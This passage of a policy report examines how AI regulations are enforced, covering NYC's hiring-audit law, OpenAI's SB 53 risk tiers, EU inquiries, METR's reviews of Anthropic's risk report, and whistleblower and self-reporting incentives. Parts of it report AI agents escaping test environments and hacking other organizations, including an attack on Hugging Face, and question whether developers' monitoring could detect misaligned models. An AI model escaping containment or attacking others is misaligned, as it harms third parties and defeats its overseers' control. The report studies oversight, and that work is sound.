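The inspectors' own choices explain much of why extra random visits had little effect. Inspectors already concentrated on the plants they expected to be dirtiest, which might receive ten visits a year, while half of all plants received fewer than one. The random visits found fewer extreme violators. In simulations based on the trial, inspections targeted by the regulator cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. That ratio depends on a model of how the regulator and the plants behave, so it is less certain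 than the finding about extra random visits.

Random checks are thus better for measuring violations than for reducing them, at least when inspectors know something about where to look. An agency can do both by reserving part of its budget for random checks. Suppose 20 of 200 companies are in serious violation and the agency can afford 40 inspections, each of which finds any violation present. If it picks all 40 companies at random, it finds four violators on average. If it instead picks 30 from a list of suspects, a third of which are violators, it finds 10, and 10 random inspections among the remaining companies find about one more. The agency can also use the random inspections to estimate how many violators its list misses, though at 10 inspections a year it would need several years to get a usable estimate.

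A new AI office may not be able to target inspections as well as Gujarat's inspectors, who had years of pollution readings and penalties to guide them. Duflo and colleagues consider even those inspectors' information poor and conclude that better monitoring would reduce emissions. An AI office could use reports from cloud providers, incident records and complaints from employees to target its inspections. With about 10 frontier developers, it could visit all of them every year and choose which models and safeguards to examine. For hiring software, employers would far outnumber inspectors, so the office would still have to choose which companies to visit.

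### Experiments on AI auditing

Recent AI-related experiments have tested auditors' skills and people's behavior in simulated races, but not the behavior of companies facing penalties. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), 71 auditors tried to make a generative AI system fail, with and without help from an AI assistant. The share of successful attempts rose from 4.0% without the assistant to 14.2% with it. Thirty auditors did better with the assistant, six did worse, and 35 found no failure either way.

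The auditors made only about four attempts each per condition, and a professional team with weeks to work would find more. But the result suggests that an AI auditor can be honest, well paid and independent and still miss the failure. The reform in Gujarat didn't have to solve this problem, because the auditors there knew how to measure pollution but lacked a reason to report it truthfully. A developer's clean audit is weak evidence unless somebody has also tested the auditor, for example by planting known faults in a model and counting how many the auditor finds.

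*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants recruited online played rival companies in a technology race. In each round, they chose between safe and unsafe development while seeing their own progress and their opponent's. Falling behind drove players toward the unsafe option. Nobody audited them, and they risked far less than a company does, but the result still gives an inspector some reason to look harder at a developer that has just lost its lead.

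### Few developers and disputed judgments

A regulator would learn little from a trial like Gujarat's if the subjects were frontier developers. Suppose it audited five of ten developers, chosen at random, and found that one of the audited five and four of the other five had broken a rule. Even if audits made no difference and the same five companies would have broken the rule anyway, chance would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about a fifth of the time. Developers also watch one another, so auditing one could change how the rest behave and spoil the comparison.

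Experiments are better suited to rules that cover many parties. To detect a fall in the violation rate from 30% to 20% reliably, a city would need about 300 employers in each group, which is feasible for a rule on hiring software. The result would not apply directly to frontier developers.

The outcome is also harder to measure for AI rules. In Gujarat, the legal limit for airborne particles was 150 milligrams per cubic meter, and two competent laboratories would usually agree on whether a plant exceeded it. Some AI duties are nearly as easy to check, such as running a promised test before release. But two experts can disagree in good faith about whether a developer's safeguards against biological misuse are adequate. If a regulator paid auditors for agreeing with a second expert on such questions, the auditors would have a reason to guess what that expert thinks and keep unusual concerns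 to themselves. Accuracy bonuses therefore suit facts that can be rechecked. For questions of judgment, a regulator could instead publish both experts' reasons and investigate where they disagree.

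## Checks on AI rules already in force

Several groups have checked whether companies obey existing AI laws, but researchers have not run a trial like Gujarat's on any of them. Students searched for the audits that New York City requires, state auditors repeated the city's reviews, and a watchdog group compared OpenAI's reports with its published promises. Most of these groups could see only what companies had chosen to publish.

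### Missing audits in New York City

In the autumn of 2023, about four months after New York City began enforcing Local Law 144, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students check 391 employers for the bias audits and candidate notices the law requires (*Null Compliance*, 2024). The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages, and the researchers then verified the students' findings.

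| | Employers | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| Total | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers posted both documents. When the researchers emailed the employers, 26 replied, and two supplied audits that the students' search had missed. The students also didn't apply for jobs, so they couldn't see notices that employers send only to applicants. Most of the sample came from companies that hire Cornell graduates, and employers of less credentialed workers may behave differently.

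An employer needs an audit only if it uses a tool that the law covers, and the employer itself decides whether its tool is covered. An outsider who finds no audit therefore cannot tell whether the employer is violating the law or is exempt from it, so the 95% figure does not measure how many of these employers broke the law. Wright and colleagues call this result "null compliance." The employer may not use such a tool, may never have heard of the law, may have decided that the law does not apply, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may also be hiding an unfavorable audit, or have put the documents where nobody can find them.

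The violation rate therefore depends on how many of the 267 employers used covered tools, which nobody knows. If only the 14 with open jobs and posted audits did, none of the 267 broke the posting rule. If a fifth of the 267 did, about 74% of those users were in violation. If all of them did, the figure was 95%.

Of the 26 employers that replied when asked, 23 said the law did not apply to them, which did not settle whether they were complying. Some may have been right, because the city's final rules cover only tools with a decisive role. An adviser quoted in ION Analytics' *NYC AI Audit Law* reported that several clients put their audits aside once those rules came out. One employer in the Cornell study posted an audit with a disclaimer that its tool was not covered. Another said it had stopped using such tools for New York jobs, which complies fully with the law but looks the same to an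 outsider as hiding an audit.

The audits that employers did post look suspiciously good. They report impact ratios, each of which is the rate at which a tool selects one group divided by the rate for the most-selected group. Under a rule of thumb in American discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 can prompt an investigation. Only 9 of the 386 ratios in the posted audits were below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that threshold, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

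Wright and colleagues cannot prove that employers hid bad results, but the law gives employers a reason to hide them. It requires employers to publish the ratios but sets no minimum. Posting a poor audit could expose an employer to a federal discrimination case, which could cost far more than the city fine it might face for hiding the audit.

### What the city's reviewers missed

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, published a review of how New York City had enforced its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had examined the audits posted by 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems.

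Null compliance can't explain this gap, because these companies had posted their audits and city staff had looked at them. If all 17 problems were real violations and included the one the city found, the department detected about 6% of the violations in the documents it examined. If only half were real, it still detected only about 12%.

An agency would not notice this kind of failure by counting its inspections. In the simple inspection game, inspections that find only one violation in 17 would raise the share of companies in violation from 5% to 85%. Fixing the problem may require few new resources, however, because the department's reviewers had not used its own "Enforcement Workbook" or consulted the city's technology office. The department has since accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including staff training and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools.

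The department also relied on complaints, but when the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 hotline about hiring tools, 75% of their test calls never reached the department. If the department had handled complaints as poorly as it handled the 32 audits, an applicant who called about a defective audit would have had about a 1.5% chance of getting the city to recognize the problem. The odds would probably have been better for a specific complaint, because the reviewer would have known where to look. But few applicants would have gotten as far as complaining, since even trained students often failed to find the documents.

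New York City's violation rate can't be found by dividing the 17 problems by the 32 companies, which gives 53%. One company may account for several problems, and all 17 are only potential violations that the companies could dispute. All 32 companies had also posted an audit, which few employers do. Employers that posted nothing might comply far less often, or the law might not cover them.

### OpenAI's missing risk tiers

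In May 2026 OpenAI published its safety framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which SB 53 requires it to follow. Its risk tiers cover cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI committed to assessing each new model in all four categories and assigning it a tier from one to three, with different safeguards for each tier.

In September the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times by releasing models without these tiers. The models were a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the documents OpenAI published with the models had no section for any of the four categories and did not mention the tiers.

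OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. It had assessed the models under an older policy, the Preparedness Framework, and had given Astra that policy's highest rating for cyber risk. OpenAI calls the older policy the foundation of its approach and says the newer one explains how its practices align with regulation. The Midas Project objects that the Preparedness Framework includes no assessment of loss of control, so the older ratings cannot replace the missing tier in that category.

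Anyone can confirm online that the published reports omit the tiers. The public can't tell whether OpenAI assigned tiers privately, but the Attorney General could find out by demanding the company's records. Lawyers can disagree about how much of such an assessment the company had to publish. If each release counted as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $3 million.

The Midas Project had made a similar allegation in February, six weeks after the law took effect. According to *OpenAI May Have Violated California's New AI Safety Law* (2026), a post on the small blog Intelligibberish, OpenAI had rated GPT-5.3-Codex a "high" cybersecurity risk, and the group alleged that the company released it without the safeguards its own policy required at that level. That claim is harder for an outsider to check, because a company can have a safeguard in its systems without describing it in any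 document.

After the September subpoena, the Attorney General sued OpenAI over a different matter on November 16 in San Francisco (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* opens with allegations about a July cyberattack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The state accuses OpenAI of testing models without proper oversight even though it knew they were dangerous.

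The complaint's caption cites California's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, which are much older than SB 53. The state wants a court order as well as civil penalties. An order could change how OpenAI tests its models, whereas OpenAI is large enough to easily pay a few $1 million fines. An allegation about missing tiers makes a weaker case because no one can point to a victim.

### Promises that companies write for themselves

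The Midas Project could make its September case from public documents because OpenAI had made a specific promise. If the company had promised only to "assess risks appropriately," an outsider could hardly have shown a breach. Companies that make precise promises therefore face more legal risk under SB 53 than companies that make vague ones.

Suppose a developer makes 20 specific promises about what it will publish with each new model, and has a 5% chance of breaking each one under deadline pressure. On average it breaks one promise per release, and a watchdog will probably notice. If the developer replaces the 20 promises with one general sentence, it can do exactly the same safety work and have no detectable breaches, so a regulator who counted breaches would record an improvement.

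Some developers appear to keep their legal commitments separate from their broader ones. When OpenAI announced its new framework, it said that the Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements. Anthropic has a "frontier compliance framework" alongside its main safety policy. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, criticized this document as weaker than the main policy and said it contained no binding provisions on models used inside the company. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended it as necessary for flexibility. If Calvin is right, the state would have little to enforce when Anthropic uses a dangerous model internally without releasing it.

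These two cases do not prove that the law made companies' promises weaker. OpenAI's legal framework covers loss of control, which its older policy does not, so a legal duty can also lead a company to promise more. Developers have other reasons to be specific, such as reassuring business customers.

Some vagueness may also be unavoidable. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra argues that companies do not yet make structured, standardized safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there is no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. A developer could fully keep a promise to run a particular test even though the test reveals little about the danger.

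Under the "trust but verify" approach that Ziosi describes, companies design their own safety practices and public bodies check the results. This lets a company avoid a detectable breach by leaving a danger rating out of its framework. Companies know more than legislators about how to test their models, so it makes sense to let them choose the methods. But the state could still set what they must report, for example by requiring every developer to publish a rating for each listed danger and the evidence behind it. Omitting a rating would then be a detectable breach.

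### The first European inquiries

The European Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models in August 2026. In October, it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail about incidents in which their AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other organizations, including whether the breaches had affected organizations in the EU.

Bloomberg reported on December 4 that formal investigations could open that month or in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A spokesperson said that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. A request is not a finding that anyone broke the law. An absence of fines by the end of 2026 would not be evidence of good compliance either, because the Commission will have had its powers for only five months.

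The Commission can ask for internal information that no watchdog group could get. But its first inquiries were about incidents that the companies had already disclosed, so those inquiries don't show how well it would detect a violation that a company did not disclose.

The companies may also argue that the Act does not apply. It exempts research, and both companies' incidents happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources said that the incidents could still count as failures of risk assessment, while lawyers quoted in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) disputed the Act's scope. If the exemption covers this kind of testing, an AI agent could do serious damage without its developer violating the Act, and even perfect detection would find no violation.

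New York City has a similar problem with scope, but the employer's own view usually prevails because Local Law 144 provides no formal way to challenge it. The Commission, by contrast, can adopt its own interpretation and defend it in court. Whichever way the court ruled, other developers would also learn which rules apply to their testing, which would reduce violations caused by honest disagreement.

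### A reviewer with access to internal evidence

Anthropic let METR read an internal version of its August 2026 risk report. In the public version, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk posed by misaligned models (models that pursue goals their developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low" (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). METR's task was to judge whether "low" was right.

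Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with the rating as a best guess, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They did not think Anthropic's safeguards or training justified it. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

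The review was a voluntary check on the quality of a company's evidence, not on its compliance with a law. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as "relatively lightweight," because they saw only the internal report, not the data behind it. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. But if developers often used such vetoes, the public would see mostly favorable reviews, as it may see mostly favorable bias audits in New York.

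In November METR published a second review, which covered the section on AI systems that automate AI research. This time Anthropic shared extensive internal data. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in use in July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's threshold for an early warning.

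The two versions of Anthropic's report also differed in certainty. The company told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and it considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. The public statement may have been accurate, but readers could not tell from it how close the estimate was to two.

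METR had greater access for this review, but it disclosed in the accompanying *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster. Outsiders can read METR's conclusions but cannot check most of the reasoning behind them. A public authority with the same access could at least act on secret evidence, for example by ordering a company to fix a safeguard.

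### Conduct that leaves nothing to check

An outsider can use published documents to count missing frameworks, absent risk tiers and defective bias audits. The documents do not show whether staff ran a promised test properly, whether a safeguard worked after release, or what a company did with a model that it used only internally. The number of documentary breaches is also a poor proxy for such conduct, because a company can have complete paperwork and weak safeguards, or the reverse.

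Sometimes the company itself does not know about a problem. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic disclosed in its August report that one of its classifiers, or filters for dangerous requests, had left a gap for eleven months before the company noticed. California states in its complaint against OpenAI that the company learned of the attack on Hugging Face only when Hugging Face told it, days after it happened. An auditor who read every internal report before the companies found out would have found nothing about either problem.

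A developer's own monitoring limits what an auditor can find in its files. Suppose a developer notices and records 40% of its safeguard failures, and an auditor with full access finds 90% of those. The auditor then finds 36% of all failures. A perfect auditor would raise that figure only to 40%, while monitoring that caught 80% of failures would raise it to 72% with the original auditor. To find failures the developer missed, the auditor would have to test the safeguards directly.

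## Whistleblowers: case studies and reward programmes

Employees often know about violations that aren't recorded in any file an auditor could request. For example, if a manager tells a team to skip a promised safety test, everyone on the team knows about the decision even if the developer keeps no record of it.

Suppose 20 people at a developer know about a violation and each has a 2% chance of reporting it within a year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%. If only five people know, the chance is about 10%, so a developer hiding a violation has a reason to tell as few people as possible. The 33% is too high if the employees influence one another, for example by each waiting for somebody else to speak first.

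Employee reports improve detection only if the authority acts on them. If audits have a 10% yearly chance of finding the same violation, and the authority acts on half of the violations that employees report, the combined detection probability over the year is about 25%. If the authority acts on all of them, it is about 40%.

### An employee's decision

An employee deciding whether to report can expect some mixture of reward, moral satisfaction and punishment. In a simple model, the employee reports when

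b × (R + M) > r × L

where b is the chance that the authority believes the report and acts on it, R is the reward, and M is what stopping the violation is worth to the employee in money. On the other side, r is the chance of retaliation and L is the loss it would cause, including pay, equity and future career. Some people would also feel better for having spoken even if nobody listened, which the formula leaves out.

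Suppose a researcher thinking of reporting a violation sees a 25% chance of being believed, which would stop the violation and earn them a $200,000 reward, and a 60% chance of retaliation, which would cost them $1.5 million. The expected reward is $50,000 and the expected loss is $900,000. The researcher reports only if stopping the violation is worth more than $3.4 million to them.

| Change to the example | What stopping the violation must be worth |
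|---|---|
| None | $3.4 million |
| Reward doubles to $400,000 | $3.2 million |
| Chance of being believed rises to 50% | $1.6 million |
| Chance of retaliation falls to 20% | $1.0 million |

Rewards of this size matter much less than protection from retaliation or an authority that acts on what it hears.

### Thirty well-known cases

Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, examined what whistleblowers wanted and what happened to them. They drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a group in Washington. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries, from intelligence to energy. They spent 90 minutes to three hours researching each case, mostly using interviews and press reports. Where some facts were unknown, they give results as ranges. The low end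 is the result if none of the unclear cases had the feature in question, and the high end is the result if all of them did.

| Feature | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Worked for the organization responsible | At least 90% |
| Had a moral motive | At least 87% |
| Had a grudge | At least 33% |
| Had a financial motive | 27% |
| Feared retaliation | 43–83% |
| Doubted that anyone would act | 40–83% |
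| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Suffered harm to their career | 43–57% |
| Received death threats | 13–23% |
| Sought anonymity | 13% |

Many of the whistleblowers had more than one motive. At least two thirds first reported the wrongdoing within a year of discovering it, but where the wrongdoing was continuous and its end date is known, it lasted a median of three years. That may be soon enough for a rule about ordinary harms, but it could easily be too late for one about catastrophic risks.

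The lists include only people who spoke up, were heard and became well known, so a high share of moral motives among them doesn't show that moral concern is enough to make people report. Suppose 100 employees learn of violations, 90 of them are morally troubled, and 10 report, nine of whom are troubled. Then 90% of the whistleblowers have a moral motive, but 81 of the 90 troubled employees stay silent. Beri and Baker looked for information about colleagues who had stayed silent, but found too little to publish.

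The anonymity figure is probably the most distorted, because whistleblowers who stay anonymous rarely become famous. The lists also leave out employees whose managers fixed the problem when they heard about it. That omission may make internal channels look worse than they are, since half of the 30 first reported internally but at least 83% had gone outside by their last report. The retaliation figure could be too high, because dismissals make better news stories, or too low, because the employees who expected the worst retaliation may never have spoken up.

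The financial figure is weak evidence of how people would respond to rewards, since only four of the 30 used a legal process that could have paid them. The sample is also so small that, even if it were perfectly representative, a result of 13% would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 4% to 31%.

### Who exposes corporate fraud

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) studied a larger and less selective sample of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. The three economists, who also used the fall of Arthur Andersen to estimate how much fraud goes undetected, read about 800 news items on each case to find out who first set the revelation in motion. By that test, the Enron whistleblower was the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal, not Sherron Watkins, the employee the press credited.

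Companies themselves revealed about 30% of the frauds, often after a change of managers or a financial crisis. Of the remaining 152, employees exposed 17%, more than any other group. Auditors exposed about 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator responsible for catching such frauds, exposed 7%. Employees come across evidence at work, whereas a regulator has to search for it.

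The study also provides the best evidence in this section on rewards. Under the False Claims Act, a person who exposes a fraud against the US government can collect 15% to 30% of the money recovered. Such frauds are common in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the healthcare frauds but only 14% of those in other industries. The gap remained after Dyck and colleagues controlled for healthcare's heavy regulation and for how hierarchical each industry is. But the percentages imply that the sample had only about 20 healthcare frauds, and healthcare may differ from other industries in some unmeasured way.

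Three whistleblowers whose cases had settled received $35 million, $35 million and $70 million, after waiting between five and ten years. Most employee whistleblowers got nothing comparable, and 82% of those who gave their names said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had lost much of their former role. More than a third hid their identity, which supports the suspicion that the 13% figure is too low.

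Half of the auditors that exposed a fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with about 15% of those that audited a fraudulent company and did not expose it. An auditor hired by a frontier developer under the Illinois law would have a similar incentive to keep quiet.

Dyck and colleagues found no sign that the whistleblower protections in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made employees more likely to speak up. Their data end in 2004, which is early to judge the Act's effect. Narrow eligibility may also help explain the result. In 2010, two senators complained that the Labor Department had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 complaints under the Act, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary of a public company (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026, *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*).

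### The SEC's reward program

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress let the SEC pay whistleblowers. The SEC awards 10% to 30% of the money it collects when a tip leads to sanctions of more than $1 million. Beri and Baker report that the program recovered more than $4 billion in penalties between 2010 and 2023. Some of those cases might have come to light without the program, so the total may overstate what it added.

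In fiscal year 2024 the SEC received about 24,980 tips and gave awards to 47 people. The ratio gives an idea of how much sorting the staff have to do, though it isn't a success rate, because awards usually follow tips from earlier years. With a team of 30 to 50, each person would handle about 500 to 830 tips a year.

SEC whistleblower awards also depend on who runs the agency. *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), by the law firm Debevoise, reports that awards fell steeply to $60 million in fiscal year 2025 and gives stricter scrutiny of claims as one explanation. An employee who gives up a career this year has to guess how generous the SEC will be several years from now.

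### What a share of an AI fine would pay

SB 53 provides no rewards for whistleblowers. If California adopted the SEC's percentages, a whistleblower whose tip led to the maximum fine of $1 million would receive between $100,000 and $300,000. If it also adopted the SEC's threshold, the whistleblower would receive nothing, because the SEC pays rewards only when sanctions exceed $1 million.

Gitau and colleagues put the median total pay of engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity. The reward would therefore equal two to six and a half months' pay. For the researcher in the example to report for the money alone, the reward would have to be $3.6 million. That would require a fine of $12 million if the reward were 30% of the fine, or $36 million if it were 10%.

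Beri and Baker recommend paying whistleblowers a larger percentage of the fine than the SEC does, because AI employees may sacrifice unusually lucrative careers. But even 100% of California's maximum fine would be too little for this researcher. The low ceiling on fines weakens deterrence by limiting both what the developer can lose and what an informant can gain.

The same percentages would work much better for chip exports. A whistleblower's share of the $252 million that Applied Materials paid would have been between $25 million and $76 million. Evidence of smuggling is also easier for an official to judge than evidence of a weak safeguard, because an employee can hand over invoices and shipping records.

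A government could instead pay a fixed reward from public funds. At $5 million for each confirmed case of a developer disabling a critical safeguard, three cases a year would cost $15 million. But Beri and Baker warn that a reward larger than the fine invites collusion. If the fine were $1 million, a developer and an employee could stage a violation, collect the reward and share the $4 million left after paying the fine. The largest developers would be unlikely to risk a scandal for that amount, but a struggling company might. The government could reduce this risk by refusing to pay anyone who took part in the violation, though that would also exclude some of the people who know most about it.

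Another remedy is to replace what the whistleblower loses. Gitau and colleagues suggest accelerated vesting, which gives an employee full ownership of promised shares early. If the researcher in the example had an 80% chance of recovering all $1.5 million after retaliation, stopping the violation would need to be worth only about $0.5 million to them, down from $3.4 million. The employer would also have less to gain from threats.

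### Fine-insured bounties

The economist Robin Hanson proposed a more radical system in *Privately Enforced & Punished Crime*. Everyone would have to carry at least a few million dollars of insurance against fines. Courts would punish almost every crime with a fine, which the insurer would pay, and private bounty hunters would collect a reward for proving a violation. In a follow-up, *Bounty Hunter Blackmail*, Hanson sets the fine at the harm divided by the chance of being caught, plus enforcement costs, which is close to Polinsky and Shavell's formula.

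The insurance is meant to solve the judgment-proof problem and to give the insurer a financial reason to watch the developer. Suppose the fine for dropping a safeguard is $4 billion and an insurer thinks a developer has a 5% chance of incurring it in a year. The insurer must charge at least $200 million for that year. If the developer lets the insurer inspect its safeguards and the estimate falls to 1%, the premium can fall to $40 million.

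*Fine-insured bounties as AI deterrent*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applied the system to AI. In its example, Arkansas imposes a $1,000 fine on anyone who tries to advance AI and gives the money to whoever turns them in. A project with more employees would have more potential informants, and even weak grounds for suspicion, such as a record of buying many AI chips, could raise someone's insurance premium. The post calls its proposal a "hare-brained scheme" and aims to stop AI development altogether, but the same mechanism could enforce a narrower rule.

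The post also mentions that when the whole fine goes to the informant, a violator who turns themselves in pays the fine to themselves. A developer that expected exposure could arrange for a friendly employee to report first and return the money. Hanson warns that a large gap between the fine and the bounty can lead hunters or governments to create crimes for profit. For instance, an engineer responsible for running a safety test could skip it and then report the omission.

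No insurer could cover a catastrophe, so fines would still have to target the dangerous act. Courts would also have to decide quickly and accurately whether a safeguard was adequate, with large sums at stake. Compulsory insurance may be the most useful part of the scheme for AI regulators, who could adopt it without paying bounty hunters.

### Objections to paying for tips

Rewards attract false tips as well as true ones. Beri and Baker argue that false reports damage compliance only when they lead to wrongful penalties. Dyck and colleagues found that where rewards were available, a smaller share of the lawsuits against healthcare companies were frivolous. But those cases had to get past lawyers and judges, so they don't show how many useless tips officials had to read first. A new AI office with a small staff could lose a serious warning among the useless ones, much as New York City's hotline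 lost most test calls about hiring tools.

Payment could also crowd out moral motives if employees come to see reporting as something people do for money. Wallmeier's 2023 review of experiments, which Beri and Baker cite, found that rewards make people more likely to report, but the evidence on crowding out is mixed. In Kesselheim and colleagues' 2010 study, pharmaceutical whistleblowers gave integrity, justice and altruism as their main motives even though they stood to receive a share of the money recovered. People tend to describe their own motives favourably, so the healthcare comparison is stronger evidence. If crowding out outweighed the incentive to report, employees should have exposed fewer frauds in healthcare.

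A third worry is that employees will go straight to the government when the company could have fixed the problem sooner. The Justice Department's pilot program, launched in 2024, pays only for information the government doesn't already have, which Debevoise says makes employees more likely to report outside first. No study cited here measures how often this happens. The delay could be dangerous when a safeguard is missing, since a company can withdraw a model within hours and an agency may take months to open a case. A reward program could remove much of the incentive to report outside first by treating an internal report as if the government had received it the same day.

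Trade secrets are the easiest of these problems to manage. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains that since 2016, federal law has protected people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This protection doesn't cover reports of a danger that breaks no law. LawAI also warns against protecting every disclosure, because a rival could hire an employee to obtain a model's weights, and publishing details of a dangerous capability could help others copy it. A secure government channel avoids most of this risk if the government can keep the information secret.

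### Legal protection in December 2026

SB 53 protects employees who report a violation of the Act or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, but it covers only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous way to report internally.

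An engineer outside the safety staff still has some protection. California's general whistleblower law covers employees who report a violation of any law, which now includes SB 53, to the government or within their company. A developer should not be able to lawfully fire an engineer for reporting that it broke its published framework. The gap in protection is largest for someone outside the safety staff who sees a grave danger that violates no rule.

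The EU's Whistleblower Directive has covered reports of AI Act violations since August 2, 2026. It protects contractors and job applicants as well as employees, and in some circumstances people who go to the press. It would probably do little for an engineer fired in San Francisco by an American company.

Congress has not yet passed a federal equivalent. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and in June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill. The Act would protect employees and independent contractors who report a violation of federal law or a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. They would need only a reasonable belief that they were right. An employee who suffered retaliation could get their job back and receive double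 their lost pay.

Gitau and colleagues, who support the bill, point out several gaps. It would not cover reports of state-law violations, so an employee who exposed a breach of SB 53 might have no federal protection. It also would not clearly cover outside evaluators, replace lost equity or stop an employer from withdrawing a worker's visa sponsorship. And it protects reports of a danger only where the company failed to "appropriately respond", which the employer could dispute in every case.

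Proving retaliation is hard under any of these laws. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had objected to a product launch weeks earlier, but the company said the two were unrelated (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). California presumes retaliation when an employer punishes a worker within 90 days of a protected report, unless the employer can show otherwise. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to adopt the same rule.

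Placing government evaluators inside AI companies would rely less on employees' courage. A draft bill called the SAFE AI Act would do this, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Evaluators paid by the government would have no shares in the developer to lose, though employees could still hide things from them.

### Agreements that silence employees

In 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticize the company, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused and put nearly $2 million at risk. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter complaining that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns.

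Such an agreement can deter reports even if no court would enforce it. An employee who thinks there is a 20% chance of losing $2 million in equity faces an expected loss of $400,000, which is more than the largest reward that the SEC's percentages would yield from one SB 53 fine. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, found in March 2026 that sweeping agreements discourage reports partly because employees don't know the terms are unenforceable.

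The federal bill would stop a company from enforcing an agreement against someone who had made a protected report, but the company could still ask employees to sign it. SB 53 goes further by banning contracts that prevent protected reports, though only for the employees it covers. The SEC's Rule 21F-17 prohibits any action that impedes people from contacting the SEC, including asking them to sign such an agreement. Sayidali and colleagues report that the SEC brought a record number of cases under the rule in fiscal year 2024, one of which ended in an $18 million penalty. Debevoise says that the agency has since given such cases lower priority.

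A similar ban for AI developers would be unusually easy to enforce. Companies tend to give many employees the same contract, so a regulator could demand the standard versions from all 10 or so frontier developers and read them within a few days. Secret side agreements would be harder to find, but each one needs a signature from someone who could report it.

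## Self-reporting: the theory and the record of AI incidents

A company usually knows more about its own violations than any inspector, auditor or employee does. It will seldom report them if it must then pay the full fine, because staying silent gives it a good chance of paying nothing. An enforcer can change that by setting lower fines for companies that report their own violations.

### How large the discount should be

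Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, calculated how much less. Suppose the fine for a violation is $40 million and the chance of detection is 25%. A company that stays silent expects to pay $10 million. If the law charges $9.9 million to a company that reports itself, reporting is slightly cheaper. In general, a violator that faces a fine s with probability p reports when the reduced penalty r is no higher than the expected fine:

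r ≤ p × s

The scheme hardly changes deterrence, even though the discount is about $30 million. Before the scheme, a company broke the rule if it stood to gain more than $10 million, and that threshold is now $9.9 million.

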